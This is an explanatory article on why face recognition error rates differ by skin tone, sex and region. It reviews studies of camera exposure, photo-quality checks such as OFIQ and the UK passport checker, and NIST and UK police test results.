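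| Group | ArcFace, middle | ArcFace, extreme | Commercial, middle | Commercial, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | 9.6 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| Caucasian women | 35.9 | 101.4 | 52.8 | 92.1 |
| African-American men | 37.4 | 46.2 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| African-American women | 327.3 | 518.8 | 26.3 | 28.5 |

In every row, extreme brightness was associated with 1.1 to 2.8 times as many false matches. With ArcFace, the differences between groups were far larger than this effect. Even in the middle brightness range, African-American women had 34 times as many false matches as Caucasian men. Both pictures were among the darkest 15% in only about 4% of the comparisons between African-American women, so relighting those pictures couldn't close the gap.

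With the commercial matcher, African-American men had the fewest false matches. Both matchers compared the same photographs, so the change in the groups' ranking must come from the software.

When one picture was dark and the other bright, false matches became rarer. This isn't much of an advantage, because similarity scores fell more for pairs of pictures of the same person than for pairs of different people.

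Wu and colleagues explain the effect of exposure by the amount of detail left in the skin. They calculated

Σ |B − B̄| P(B)

where P(B) is the share of skin pixels with brightness B, and B̄ is the average brightness of the face. The result is the average distance of a pixel from that average. If half the pixels are at 150 and half are at 190, it is 20. For African-American men it was about 24 in the darkest pictures, 35 in the middle range and 27 in the brightest. For Caucasian men the figures were 23, 35 and 25. Two strangers score as more alike when there is less detail to distinguish them. But in the middle range, pictures of African-American men had as much of this detail as pictures of Caucasian men.

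For all four groups, recognition generally worked best when the average brightness of the skin was between 160 and 205. About 60% of the pictures of Caucasians were in this range, compared with about a quarter of the pictures of African Americans. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the light for each person until their skin brightness is within the range.

This capture target is the same for everyone, but people need different amounts of light to meet it. Suppose a camera is set so that a white surface just reaches the maximum pixel value. With the textbook tone curve, skin at Lu and colleagues' Caucasian average has a value of about 145, and skin at their African average about 94. To reach 160, the lighter face needs about a quarter more light and the darker face more than three times as much. A white collar would then clip, and the dark skin would look lighter than it is. Google designed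 Real Tone to avoid lightening people's skin in this way, but for face recognition, detail matters more than accurate skin tone.

The benefit of reaching the target seems modest. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy with d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between the average score for pairs of images of the same person and the average for pairs of images of different people, divided by the typical spread of the scores. A higher d′ is better. Narrowing the middle range to the best band raised d′ from 8.9 to 9.2 for Caucasian men and from 9.9 to 10.0 for African-American men.

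They also measured the brightness of the pictures, not of the people's skin, so their data can't fully separate the effects of poor light from those of very dark skin. Separating them would require photographs of the same people at several light levels.

### Exposure and missed matches

Poor photographs mainly cause matchers to miss true matches, according to NIST. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) followed up Wu and colleagues' work by comparing only pictures of the same person. They used the MORPH photographs of women to avoid complications from beards. The 2,798 Caucasian women gave about 33,000 pairs of pictures, and the 5,929 African-American women gave about 83,000. An ArcFace matcher scored each pair, and the team again measured brightness from the grey values of the facial skin.

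Calculated from the published results, the average score was about 0.72 for the Caucasian women and 0.76 for the African-American women, where 1 is a perfect match. The d′ between the two groups was about 0.52. A lower d′ is better here, since zero would mean the groups had equal average scores.

In the first experiment, Pangelinan and colleagues calculated the difference in median skin brightness between the two pictures in each pair. They matched each Caucasian pair with an African-American pair that had the same difference, then kept the pairs with the smallest differences, regardless of how bright the pictures were. With 10,000 pairs from each group, the gap shrank by 24%. With the 1,000 most closely matched in brightness, whose pictures differed by half a brightness level on average, it shrank by 46.8%.

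In the second experiment, the team examined brightness within each face. A graph of how many skin pixels have each brightness may have one peak or several. Pairs of one-peak pictures had lower scores in both groups, but the faults in the pictures differed between the groups. In one-peak pictures of Caucasian women, the peak was mostly close to white, and in 40% of these pictures at least a quarter of the skin was almost pure white. In those of African-American women, the peak could also be at the dark end. After the team discarded every pair that included a one-peak picture, the gap shrank most for pairs in which at least one picture had three or more peaks.

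The third experiment also excluded one-peak pictures. It then matched pairs so that the two pictures of a Caucasian woman had nearly the same distribution of brightness as the two pictures of an African-American woman. The table shows the main result of each experiment.

| Balanced by | Pairs per group | Reduction in gap | Rise in average score, Caucasian | Rise in average score, African-American |
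|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in brightness | 1,000 | 46.8% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Number of peaks | 3,000 | 57.6% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Similar distributions | 1,000 | 30.6% | 5.9% | 3.7% |

The third method raised both groups' scores the most but reduced the gap the least, because the African-American women's scores rose too. An audit based only on the gap would therefore rank this method last.

The results are relevant to false non-matches because both photos in each pair showed the same woman. But a higher average score doesn't show how many errors disappear. If the threshold is well below the average scores before and after the change, nearly all pairs may match in both cases.

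The team chose among existing pictures rather than taking new ones. The first experiment's best result used about 3% of the Caucasian pairs. Two mugshots with almost identical brightness may also come from the same camera or have been taken around the same time, and either could raise the score. Better lighting at the time of capture might therefore reduce the gap by less than the reported 30% to 58%.

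The same exposure fault also may not harm the same people everywhere. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) found that overexposure had more impact on darker skin, while underexposure affected light and dark skin about equally. The test measured how far the error rate fell after the worst-exposed pictures were discarded. For underexposure it barely fell, which the paper interprets as a sign of strong damage. It could equally mean that the discarded pictures weren't causing most of the errors.

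### One matcher, eleven cameras

Trials with live volunteers can test the camera more directly. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run such trials, the Biometric Technology Rallies, at a test site in Maryland since 2018. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) analysed the first rally, in which 11 commercial systems photographed a diverse group of 363 people. A single leading algorithm matched all the photos, so any difference between systems had to come from how they took the pictures.

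People with darker skin took longer to get through the camera systems and had lower similarity scores when their images were compared with other photographs of themselves. Skin reflectance, estimated from enrolment photographs, predicted both results better than self-identified race. The effect was smaller in the more accurate systems and almost negligible in the best one. If dark skin were inherently hard for the algorithm to match, the best camera should have shown a clear effect too.

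Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extended the analysis to 148 combinations of camera and algorithm from the 2019 and 2020 trials, which had 422 and 560 participants. For each combination, they fitted a statistical model that predicted same-person scores from eight characteristics, including race, age, height and the lightness of the face, and dropped the characteristics that added little. Lightness remained in 61% of the models and race in only 6%, all of which also included lightness.

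Lighter faces usually got higher scores, though some models gave lower scores to people whose skin was much lighter or darker than average. Sirotin and Vemury call differences in scores "latent" and distinguish them from differences in whether people match. The 61% of systems they report had latent differences, but did not necessarily turn away more people with dark skin.

The 2021 trial tested 50 combinations of five cameras and ten algorithms on 601 participants, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports that the best systems identified more than 98% of people in each group. The median system missed the trial's target for people with darker skin, and the worst system had a 10% difference in success rate based on skin tone.

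Vemury and Sirotin found that skin tone affected scores in 85 of 158 combinations. Scores varied with skin tone among volunteers who identified as Black or African American, but not among those who identified as White. Features that distinguish one group from another cannot easily explain a difference within one group. The pattern is consistent with cameras losing detail in dark tones, although White volunteers probably also varied less in skin lightness.

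They also found that commercial systems didn't reproduce skin tone reliably, and they partly blamed camera makers' calibration charts. The darkest skin among their volunteers had a lightness of 23, well below that of the ColorChecker's dark skin patch. Darker patches might lead makers to improve how their cameras expose and process dark skin. But the greyscale results suggest that recognition would hardly improve if the patches only corrected the skin's hue.

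In the 2022 trial, people with medium skin tones had the best results, and those with lighter or darker skin had occasional errors. Sirotin blamed the errors on over- and underexposure, telling Nextgov that "fundamentally this is a physics problem" (*DHS's Biometric Rally Reveals Strong Capabilities Reliant on Camera Configuration*, 2023). Wu and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in mugshots. Vemury added that NIST's evaluations don't reveal that cameras are a problem.

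Biometric Update's *Shiny skin ruining face biometric data?* describes a DHS patent filing for a system that scores each picture and, if the score is too low, calculates how to change the camera's settings for another attempt, which could be made while the person is still there.

### The same pictures, different software

A bad picture doesn't always cause a failure, because some software handles bad pictures better than others. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this for face detection, the step before matching, in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*. They had 624 volunteers use two travel kiosks already in limited operation. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 people, and the other failed with 44.

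The team had measured everyone's skin at the temples with a colour meter. At the worse kiosk, they estimated a failure rate of 0.45% for the lightest skin in the sample and 8.03% for the darkest, with other factors held constant. Glasses, head coverings and age also affected the failure rate. Race didn't improve the prediction once the model included skin lightness.

The problem could have come from the kiosk's camera, the more obvious cause, or from its old face detector, which was part of OpenCV, a popular free software library. Cook and colleagues ran this detector and two others on pictures from the better kiosk and on carefully taken enrolment photographs of the same volunteers. The table shows how often each detector missed a face.

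| Photographs | OpenCV's old detector | Dlib's old detector | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 0.32% | 0% | 0% |
| Better kiosk | 8.36% | 4.02% | 0% |

On the kiosk pictures, the old OpenCV detector's estimated failure rate ranged from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. The estimate for the darkest skin is imprecise, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The neural network found every face in the same pictures, so they must have contained enough information to detect the faces.

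Better photographs also solved the problem almost completely, without any change to the software. Assuming that a system will fail because its camera renders dark skin badly therefore ignores the role of the software. It is just as risky to blame the camera whenever a system fails, since an engineer who saw the worse kiosk fail might have replaced an adequate camera.

Skin tone also wasn't always the largest factor. With the other old detector, from the Dlib library, the estimated failure rate rose from almost zero for the shortest people to about 23% for the tallest. Neither matching error rate would include any of these failures.

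### Face shape, hairstyle and training data

Differences in how cameras capture skin explain much less about false matches than about false non-matches. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, African Americans had more false matches than Caucasians, but variation in skin tone didn't account for the difference. In the other, African Americans had more false non-matches than white participants, and poor capture of less reflective skin explained the difference better than race did, though not with every camera.

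K. S. Krishnapriya and colleagues tested whether dark skin causes false matches by having people rate skin tone in MORPH photographs. According to Wu and colleagues, Krishnapriya's team compared ordinary pairs of strangers with the pairs that scored as most alike. If dark skin caused false matches, it should have been more common among the high-scoring pairs, but the team found no clear evidence that it was.

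*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports that another study found accuracy fell as skin got darker but then improved for the darkest skin. Wu and colleagues warn that the study's raters were looking at celebrities, so knowing a person's race may have influenced them. Even so, the reversal doesn't fit the idea that accuracy always falls as skin gets darker.

NIST attributes the false matches that occur even in excellent pictures mainly to anatomical similarity. The matcher gives too much weight to features that many people share. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) studied a related effect, "broad homogeneity", in which commercial algorithms score people of the same sex or race as more alike. If a most-wanted list contains mostly men, an innocent man is more likely than an innocent woman to match someone on it because his face looks male.

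Researchers can rule out the camera's effect by testing face recognition on generated faces. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), software changed one attribute of an artificial face at a time, and people judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person. The experiment used 48,000 pairs and 555,000 human judgements. Three research models were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces. Nobody photographed these faces, so bad exposure at a checkpoint can't be the cause. However, the face generator learned from photographs, so it may be worse at generating faces from some groups.

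Hairstyle matters too, particularly in comparisons between men and women. Sirotin and Vemury found that men had higher same-person scores than women in 46% of their models when the stored picture came from an earlier day. With a good picture from the same day, the effect appeared less than half as often. They suspect that changes in appearance over time are the cause. Hair and make-up can change in a few months, while the underlying shape of a face hardly does. However, the same-day pictures may also have been of higher quality, so the comparison isn't perfect.

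Training data is a plausible cause of the remaining differences. *Reliability and Validity* notes that algorithms trained on one group tend to perform better on it. However, Pangelinan and colleagues report that balancing the number of people or pictures from each group in the training data doesn't seem to be an effective way to equalise accuracy.

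## Photo-quality checks: judging a picture by skin or by the white of the eye

Bad exposure can make a matcher miss true matches, so many systems score each picture first and reject it if the quality is too low. People go through these checks when they upload a passport photograph or stand at an automated gate.

Passport rules have long set a standard for how skin appears in photographs. *Machine Readable Passports*, a specification from the International Civil Aviation Organization, requires lighting and processing that "render skin tones faithfully". A clerk could check this by comparing the photograph with the applicant. Software has only the photograph, so it must either assume how bright skin should be or estimate the lighting from something else in the picture.

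### The standard and its software

The international standard for these checks, ISO/IEC 29794-5 (*Information technology*, 2025), defines one overall quality score and 27 measures of particular features, each from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. It sets no pass marks, so each passport office or border agency chooses its own.

The standard's reference software is Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ), which the company secunet wrote for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). According to BSI's *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)*, the developers took many formulas from drafts of the standard, improved them, and contributed the results to later drafts. One intended use is the European Union's Entry/Exit System, which registers non-EU travellers at the border.

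Software for identity documents must calculate dynamic range, the spread of brightness within the face, but this doesn't require anyone to reject a picture for a low score. Calculating average brightness, underexposure, overexposure and natural colour is optional. For live pictures at a gate, all five measures are optional.

### What the measures assume about skin

The exposure measures start with a histogram, a count of how many pixels have each brightness from 0 to 255. OFIQ uses the part of the face from the eyebrows to the chin, excluding the ears, which is mostly skin. A committee draft of the standard, which *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* describes, scores underexposure as

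score = 100 × (1 − share of pixels with a brightness of 0 to 25)

The draft's overexposure measure counts pixels from 247 to 255 instead. In *Face Image Quality Measures in OFIQ*, Tams (2023) reports that the developers later adjusted the exposure threshold and added an S-shaped curve, so OFIQ's scores don't follow the draft exactly.

The formula doesn't include skin colour, but its fixed cut-off affects skin tones differently. With the textbook tone curve, a brightness of 25 corresponds to about 0.6% of the light from a white surface. In a picture exposed so that white just fills the scale, average Caucasian skin falls that low only in a shadow that receives about 1/49 of the full light. The figure is about 1/18 for average African skin and about 1/6 for the darkest skin among Vemury and Sirotin's volunteers. A well-lit dark face should pass, but a much lighter shadow is enough to make part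 of it count as underexposed.

Average brightness is even more ambiguous. Average African skin in full light has a brightness of about 94, and so does average Caucasian skin in 37% of that light. A check that measures only the cheek can't distinguish a dark-skinned person in good light from a light-skinned person in poor light.

For dynamic range, the rules for passport portraits ask for at least 50% of the possible variation in brightness within the face. Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images*, describe the requirement as seven bits, or 128 of the 256 possible values. The committee draft instead uses entropy, which measures how evenly the pixels spread over those values:

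H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

score = 12.5 × H

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. If every pixel has the same brightness, the score is 0. If all 256 values are equally common, H is 8 and the score is 100.

This measure has no cut-off for darkness, but it can still give lighter skin higher scores. Suppose the light drops by half from one side of a face to the other, and the pixels are spread evenly across the resulting brightness range. Average Caucasian skin then covers about 39 brightness values and scores 66, while average African skin covers about 25 and scores 58. Real faces have more texture, but the same lighting will usually produce a narrower range on darker skin.

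A natural-colour check depends on an assumption about which colours skin can have. It should disadvantage dark skin less than a lightness check would, because the groups that Lu and colleagues measured differ far more in lightness than in a\* and b\*. But if the accepted range is based on only a few kinds of skin, the check could still reject unusual complexions. Tams found that OFIQ's colour measure had only a "marginal impact". He listed a possible replacement based on TRUST, the method in Feng's paper that uses the surrounding scene to separate skin colour from the colour of the light. The developers hadn't yet implemented this replacement.

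### How much the scores vary

According to a draft of the standard, quality measures should be insensitive to age, skin tone and ethnicity. In *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) tested this by running OFIQ on four collections of photographs.

| Collection | Pictures | People | People with a skin-tone label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MST-E, the Monk scale's reference pictures | 887 | 19 | 19 |
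| LFW, taken in everyday settings | 12,684 | 5,556 | 800 |
| FRLL, taken in a studio | 597 | 102 | 102 |
| FRGC, taken indoors and outdoors | 18,154 | 227 | 0 |

The researchers compared the ten Monk skin tones, three age groups and two genders. The Monk collection came with skin-tone labels, and the researchers labelled the other 902 by eye. Labelling by eye has the usual weakness of reading skin tone from photographs, although they chose the people in LFW with the most pictures so that one bad exposure would matter less.

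Only average brightness and dynamic range varied clearly, and both scored lower for darker skin. The difference in dynamic range was mild in LFW and clear in FRLL. In the Monk collection, the scores almost split into a lighter and a darker group, with a much larger gap for average brightness. Kabbani and colleagues plot these distributions but do not report the size of the gaps. The overall quality score did not differ noticeably.

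The FRLL result is the most informative because everyone in that collection was photographed under the same studio lights, so worse lighting can't explain the lower scores for darker faces.

*Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability* (Busch, Doersch and colleagues, 2024) summarises NIST's tests of OFIQ on well-lit photographs from immigration applications, which also found differences in the exposure measures. Underexposure values were high for people born in East and West Africa, and overexposure values were high for people born in Eastern Europe and East Asia. NIST grouped people by region of birth and used different photographs, which may explain why its results differ from those of Kabbani and colleagues.

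In a third test, *OFIQ Evaluation*, Gentric (2024) ran OFIQ on eight sets of about 10,000 pictures each, including passport photographs, live pictures from border gates and mugshots. When he set each measure's threshold to reject 1% of the pictures of lighter-skinned people, the lighting measures rejected more than 20% of the pictures of darker-skinned people. Every set had already worked well for face recognition, so many of these rejections were probably unnecessary.

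That figure warrants some caution because Gentric works for IDEMIA, which sells face recognition systems, and he used software to estimate skin tone from the pictures. If the software mistook badly lit light-skinned people for darker-skinned ones, the gap would look larger than it is, though such mistakes can't explain the FRLL result.

Gentric's larger test also shows why groups with similar-looking score distributions can have different rejection rates. Kabbani and colleagues saw no clear gender gap in the overall quality score. Gentric tested about 8 million pictures, with gender taken from passports, and found that a threshold rejecting 1% of men's pictures rejected 2.7% of women's. A threshold near the bottom of the scale affects only the lowest scores, where a small shift can multiply the number of rejections.

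Researchers haven't settled on a way to summarise these gaps. Busch and colleagues invent an example in which three groups have average quality scores of 72, 84 and 90. A fairness measure based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, gives this example a score of 0.93 out of 1. Another measure, which averages the gap in rejection rates between the best- and worst-treated groups over all relevant thresholds, gives it 0.3.

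The most useful figure for applicants would be the *incorrect sample discard rate*, the share of pictures that a check rejects even though the matcher would have handled them correctly. A related ISO standard defines this rate, but none of the three tests reports it by group.

eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large border databases, calls demographic variation in the exposure measures "a known fact" in its FAQ, *OFIQ*, and says OFIQ-2 will contain new algorithms for those measures. ISO is also preparing a technical report that will recommend thresholds for each use. According to ISO/IEC's catalogue page, *Information technology*, a working group has already drafted a second edition of the standard.

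### The UK passport-photo checker

The UK has automatically checked photos in online passport applications since 2016. The Home Office said in reply to a freedom of information request that its research had found that people with very light or very dark skin struggled to provide an acceptable photo. It launched the service anyway because it considered the overall performance good enough, according to the BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin*.

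The BBC later tested the checker itself. PetaPixel's *UK Passport Photo Checker Shows Bias Against Dark-Skinned Women* (2020) gives the share of pictures the checker rated as poor quality.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 22% |
| Men | 9% | 15% |

Darker-skinned women failed about 2.4 times as often as lighter-skinned men. Underexposure of dark skin can't explain all of this difference, because lighter-skinned women also failed about one and a half times as often as lighter-skinned men.

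In the best-known complaint, a Black student told the BBC that the checker wrongly flagged her mouth as open in five different photographs (*UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women*, 2020). The software may have misplaced the outline of her lips, so a fairer exposure measure would not necessarily have helped her.

Applicants can override a warning from the check and continue their application, but some people have to do this more often than others. The Passport Office confirmed in March 2021 that it still hadn't deployed the updated version of the software, according to Biometric Update's *UK still to apply updates to biased biometric passport scanning software*.

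### Using the eye as a grey card

The white of the eye, or *sclera*, is whitish in nearly everyone, so it could serve roughly as a grey card, showing how much light reached the face whatever the person's skin tone. The table below gives approximate brightness values, calculated with the textbook tone curve. It assumes that the sclera reflects 60% of the light, a figure invented for the example.

| Picture | Cheek | White of the eye |
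|---|---|---|
| Average Caucasian skin, full light | 145 | 202 |
| Average Caucasian skin, 37% of the light | 94 | 129 |
| Average African skin, full light | 94 | 202 |

The cheek has the same brightness in the last two pictures, but the eye shows which one lacks light.

*Eye Sclera* tested the idea on frontal pictures from FRLL. Its software detected and aligned each face, used landmarks around the eyes to cut out the sclera, and made a histogram of only those pixels. It then calculated underexposure, overexposure and dynamic range with much the same method as in the committee draft. For comparison, it made the same calculations on facial skin, excluding the eyes, eyebrows and lips.

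The researchers visually sorted the people into 17 with darker skin and 57 with lighter skin, and left out the rest. Because the studio pictures were all well exposed, they used software to create faulty versions. They then discarded the lowest-scoring pictures step by step and tracked the error rate of an ArcFace matcher. A useful check should give low scores to the pictures that cause errors, so the error rate should fall quickly as those pictures are discarded.

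The sclera predicted errors about as well as skin did for all three faults, though skin was slightly better for overexposure. The sclera's appearance also varied much less across skin tones. The table compares the histograms of one light-skinned and one dark-skinned person, using a distance that is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that don't overlap.

| Fault in both pictures | Distance between skin histograms | Distance between sclera histograms |
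|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Underexposure | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Low dynamic range | 1.00 | 0.18 |

On this measure, the sclera's advantage is smallest for underexposure, the fault that skin-based checks most often confuse with dark skin. On a second distance measure, the sclera does much better for underexposure, with a distance of 0.05 against 10.15 for skin. The data come from only two people, too few to show which result is more typical.

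The artificial faults probably also made the test easier, because software that darkens a whole picture darkens the eyes and cheeks together. In a real photograph, light from above can leave the eyes in the shadow of the brow while the cheeks are bright, and a sclera check would then flag a well-lit face as underexposed.

A sclera check can fail in other ways. Allergies, infections and dry eyes can redden the sclera, closed eyes hide it, and the researchers couldn't isolate both scleras in profile views. In a small picture, the white of each eye may cover only a few pixels, some of them mixed with the iris or eyelid. The check may also treat groups differently, because NIST's results show slightly lower eye-openness scores for East Asian men and West African women, whose pictures might therefore have fewer sclera pixels to measure.

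Unlike security camera images, passport photographs avoid some of these problems, because software for identity documents must also check that the eyes are open and visible.

The cut-offs would also need to change. If the sclera reflects 60% of the light, its brightness falls to 25 only when the light drops to about a hundredth of its proper level, but it reaches 247, the start of the overexposed range, when the light rises by only about 55%. With the draft's cut-offs, a sclera check would miss most underexposed pictures and call many usable ones overexposed.

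Even with better cut-offs, checks based on the skin and on the white of the eye would conflict. Lighting average African skin brightly enough to meet Wu and colleagues' target for recognition would turn the white of the eye solid white in the picture. The skin would then be bright enough for the matcher, but the picture would fail the eye-based check as overexposed.

The sclera is therefore better for judging whether the lighting was normal, and skin for judging whether the face has enough detail to match. If the sclera looks normal but the skin is too dark in the picture for the matcher, the camera should take another with more light rather than leave the applicant to work out what went wrong.

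## How error rates differ between groups when one threshold serves everyone

Better lighting and fairer quality checks mainly reduce missed matches. False matches depend more on the software and its threshold, and most systems use one threshold for everyone. This is because a system usually can't reconfigure itself for the person in the picture, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide to its tests of database searches.

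Reports of unequal accuracy are hard to compare because testers measure different errors and group people differently. NIST's recent tests group people by sex, age and country of birth, not by skin tone, while the main British police test uses self-reported ethnicity. A group can have many false matches but few missed matches, so calling a system "less accurate" for that group means little unless the tester specifies which error.

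### How a small shift in scores becomes a large gap

Suppose the similarity scores between different people in one group follow a bell curve, and the system's owner sets the threshold four standard deviations above the average score. About one comparison in 32,000 then gives a false match. If scores between different people in a second group average half a standard deviation higher, the same threshold gives one false match in 4,300 comparisons, about seven times the first group's rate. If they average a full standard deviation higher, the rate is one in 740, or 43 times the first group's.

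Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the same thing happens with any strict threshold. Only the most extreme scores pass it, and a small shift in the average greatly changes how many pass.

If the second group's same-person scores are also higher, it will have more false matches but fewer missed matches. NIST uses two such groups to explain what it calls the heart of the bias issue.

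### NIST's recent results

NIST measures false match rates in one-to-one comparisons for 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It compares high-quality frontal portraits of two people from the same group. It fixes one threshold for each algorithm, which gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports results for one algorithm, from the company Innovatrics, on men aged 20 to 35. The table gives the rate at which the algorithm mistook two men born in the same country for the same person.

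| Country of birth | False match rate | Compared with Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 6 times |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 9 times |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 15 times |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 15 times |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations would account for the whole gap between Poland and Ghana.

Dark skin does not explain this pattern well. Vietnamese and Ghanaian men have almost the same false match rate, although Vietnamese skin is probably lighter. Lu and colleagues did not measure Vietnamese skin, but the Thai and Chinese skin they measured reflects, on average, more than twice as much light as African skin.

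When the algorithm compared Polish men with Ghanaian men, it made at most about one false match per million comparisons. A test that pairs strangers at random will contain many of these easy comparisons, so its overall false match rate will look low even if the algorithm often confuses people from the same country.

Other developers' algorithms have different gaps from Innovatrics's. But Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that differences between groups persisted in NIST's latest one-to-one results even as the leading algorithms changed.

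NIST measures false non-matches under different conditions from false matches. It compares medium-quality airport photographs with good portraits, sets a stricter threshold (one false match in 100,000 overall), and groups people only by region of birth. An algorithm's two sets of results therefore can't be combined to describe its performance at one setting.

To test searches, NIST searches a database of 727,975 border photographs with good-quality pictures from immigration applications. It counts how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a wrong person above the threshold. In one example, this happened about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the rate for Eastern European women. In a third, the rate was never more than three times that of Eastern European women.

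Some of the factor of 200 comes from the database, which contained 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women. An East Asian woman's picture could therefore be confused with 3.4 times as many similar people. If nearly all false matches are with people of the same sex and region, correcting for this leaves a factor of about 60. The same correction raises the factor for West African women from 19 to about 50, because the database had only 10,675 of them. These figures are rough because not every algorithm searches by making separate one-to-one comparisons, but they show why NIST warns against applying its search results to other databases.

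### The 2019 study and what it implies about cameras

NIST had found the same broad pattern in December 2019, in the study that made these differences widely known. It tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million pictures of more than 8 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3.

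The large differences in false positives appeared even in the higher-quality application photographs. In an annex, NIST (2019) paired good frontal portraits of strangers, matching them first by national origin, then also by sex, and finally by age group as well. By 2022, NIST was calling the differences in false match rates "massive even in cooperative images", meaning pictures of people who face the camera and hold still. Differences in false non-match rates were small in such pictures.

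Poor photography is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the false-match gap. Some Chinese algorithms had higher false match rates for Europeans, which is better evidence for this than the quality of the photographs, since they might still record less detail in dark skin. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*, summarises NIST's finding that some algorithms developed in Asia had no gap between Asian and Caucasian faces. As with the two matchers that Wu and colleagues compared, the software must cause at least part of the gap. The most obvious explanation is the developers' training data, although a test of finished algorithms can't prove it.

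Error rates also vary with sex and age. In 2022 NIST reported results for a Canon algorithm at a threshold that gave men in their thirties and early forties one false alarm per 1,000 searches. Women of the same age had about 9 per 1,000, and girls in their early teens about 30. A camera's treatment of dark skin is unlikely to explain these differences.

The Security Industry Association (SIA), a trade body, objected that error rates can differ by a large ratio between groups and still be very low. SIA (2020) pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in NIST's mugshot tests. In one of NIST's examples, the rate was 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. The objection is fair for unlocking a phone, but not for searching a large database. At that 0.1% rate, a search for a Black woman among 100,000 other Black women would produce about 100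 false matches.

The 2019 study did include searches, which used an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots. False positives were more common for African American women, though not with every algorithm. According to Price, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. A police force choosing software may therefore not have to give up accuracy to get smaller differences between groups.

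### The UK police database

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database to identify people in CCTV, phone and doorbell pictures. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, using an algorithm from Cognitec, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The government commissioned the test in winter 2023 and published it on 4 December 2025.

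The full results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies, with some police cadets. The pictures, most of good quality, included custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies. The test database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White men and women.

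The laboratory first ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a photograph in the database. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph removed, so that any match would be false. The table shows the share of these searches that returned at least one person who scored above the threshold.

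| Group | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the error rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. An audit that checked only ethnicity would have missed this difference. The figure for Black women comes from 60 volunteers, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. Even the low end of that range is far above the rate for Black men.

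Whether a higher threshold widens the gap between groups depends on how the gap is measured. Black women's false positive rate was about 5 times that of White women at a threshold of 0.70, 12 times at 0.75, and roughly 100 times at 0.80. But the difference between the two rates fell from 57 percentage points to 35 and then 10, and many fewer Black women were falsely matched.

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 made the algorithm miss more people who were in the database. At 0.80 it missed only about 1% of people overall, with little difference between the groups. At 0.90 it produced no false positives, but it missed 17% of Black men, 9.5% of White men and 1% of Asian men. Black people as a whole had significantly more missed matches than White people at this threshold, and Asian people had significantly fewer.

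The results for Asian people fit a uniform upward shift in scores, with more false matches and fewer missed ones. Black people had more false matches at lower thresholds but also more missed matches at 0.90, which a uniform shift alone can't explain. Poor exposure could have lowered some same-person scores, but the laboratory didn't test for this.

### Who ends up on the list

When police search a database for an unknown person in a picture, a false match mostly affects someone already in the database, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so the demographic mix of the people police are looking for also influences who comes under suspicion.

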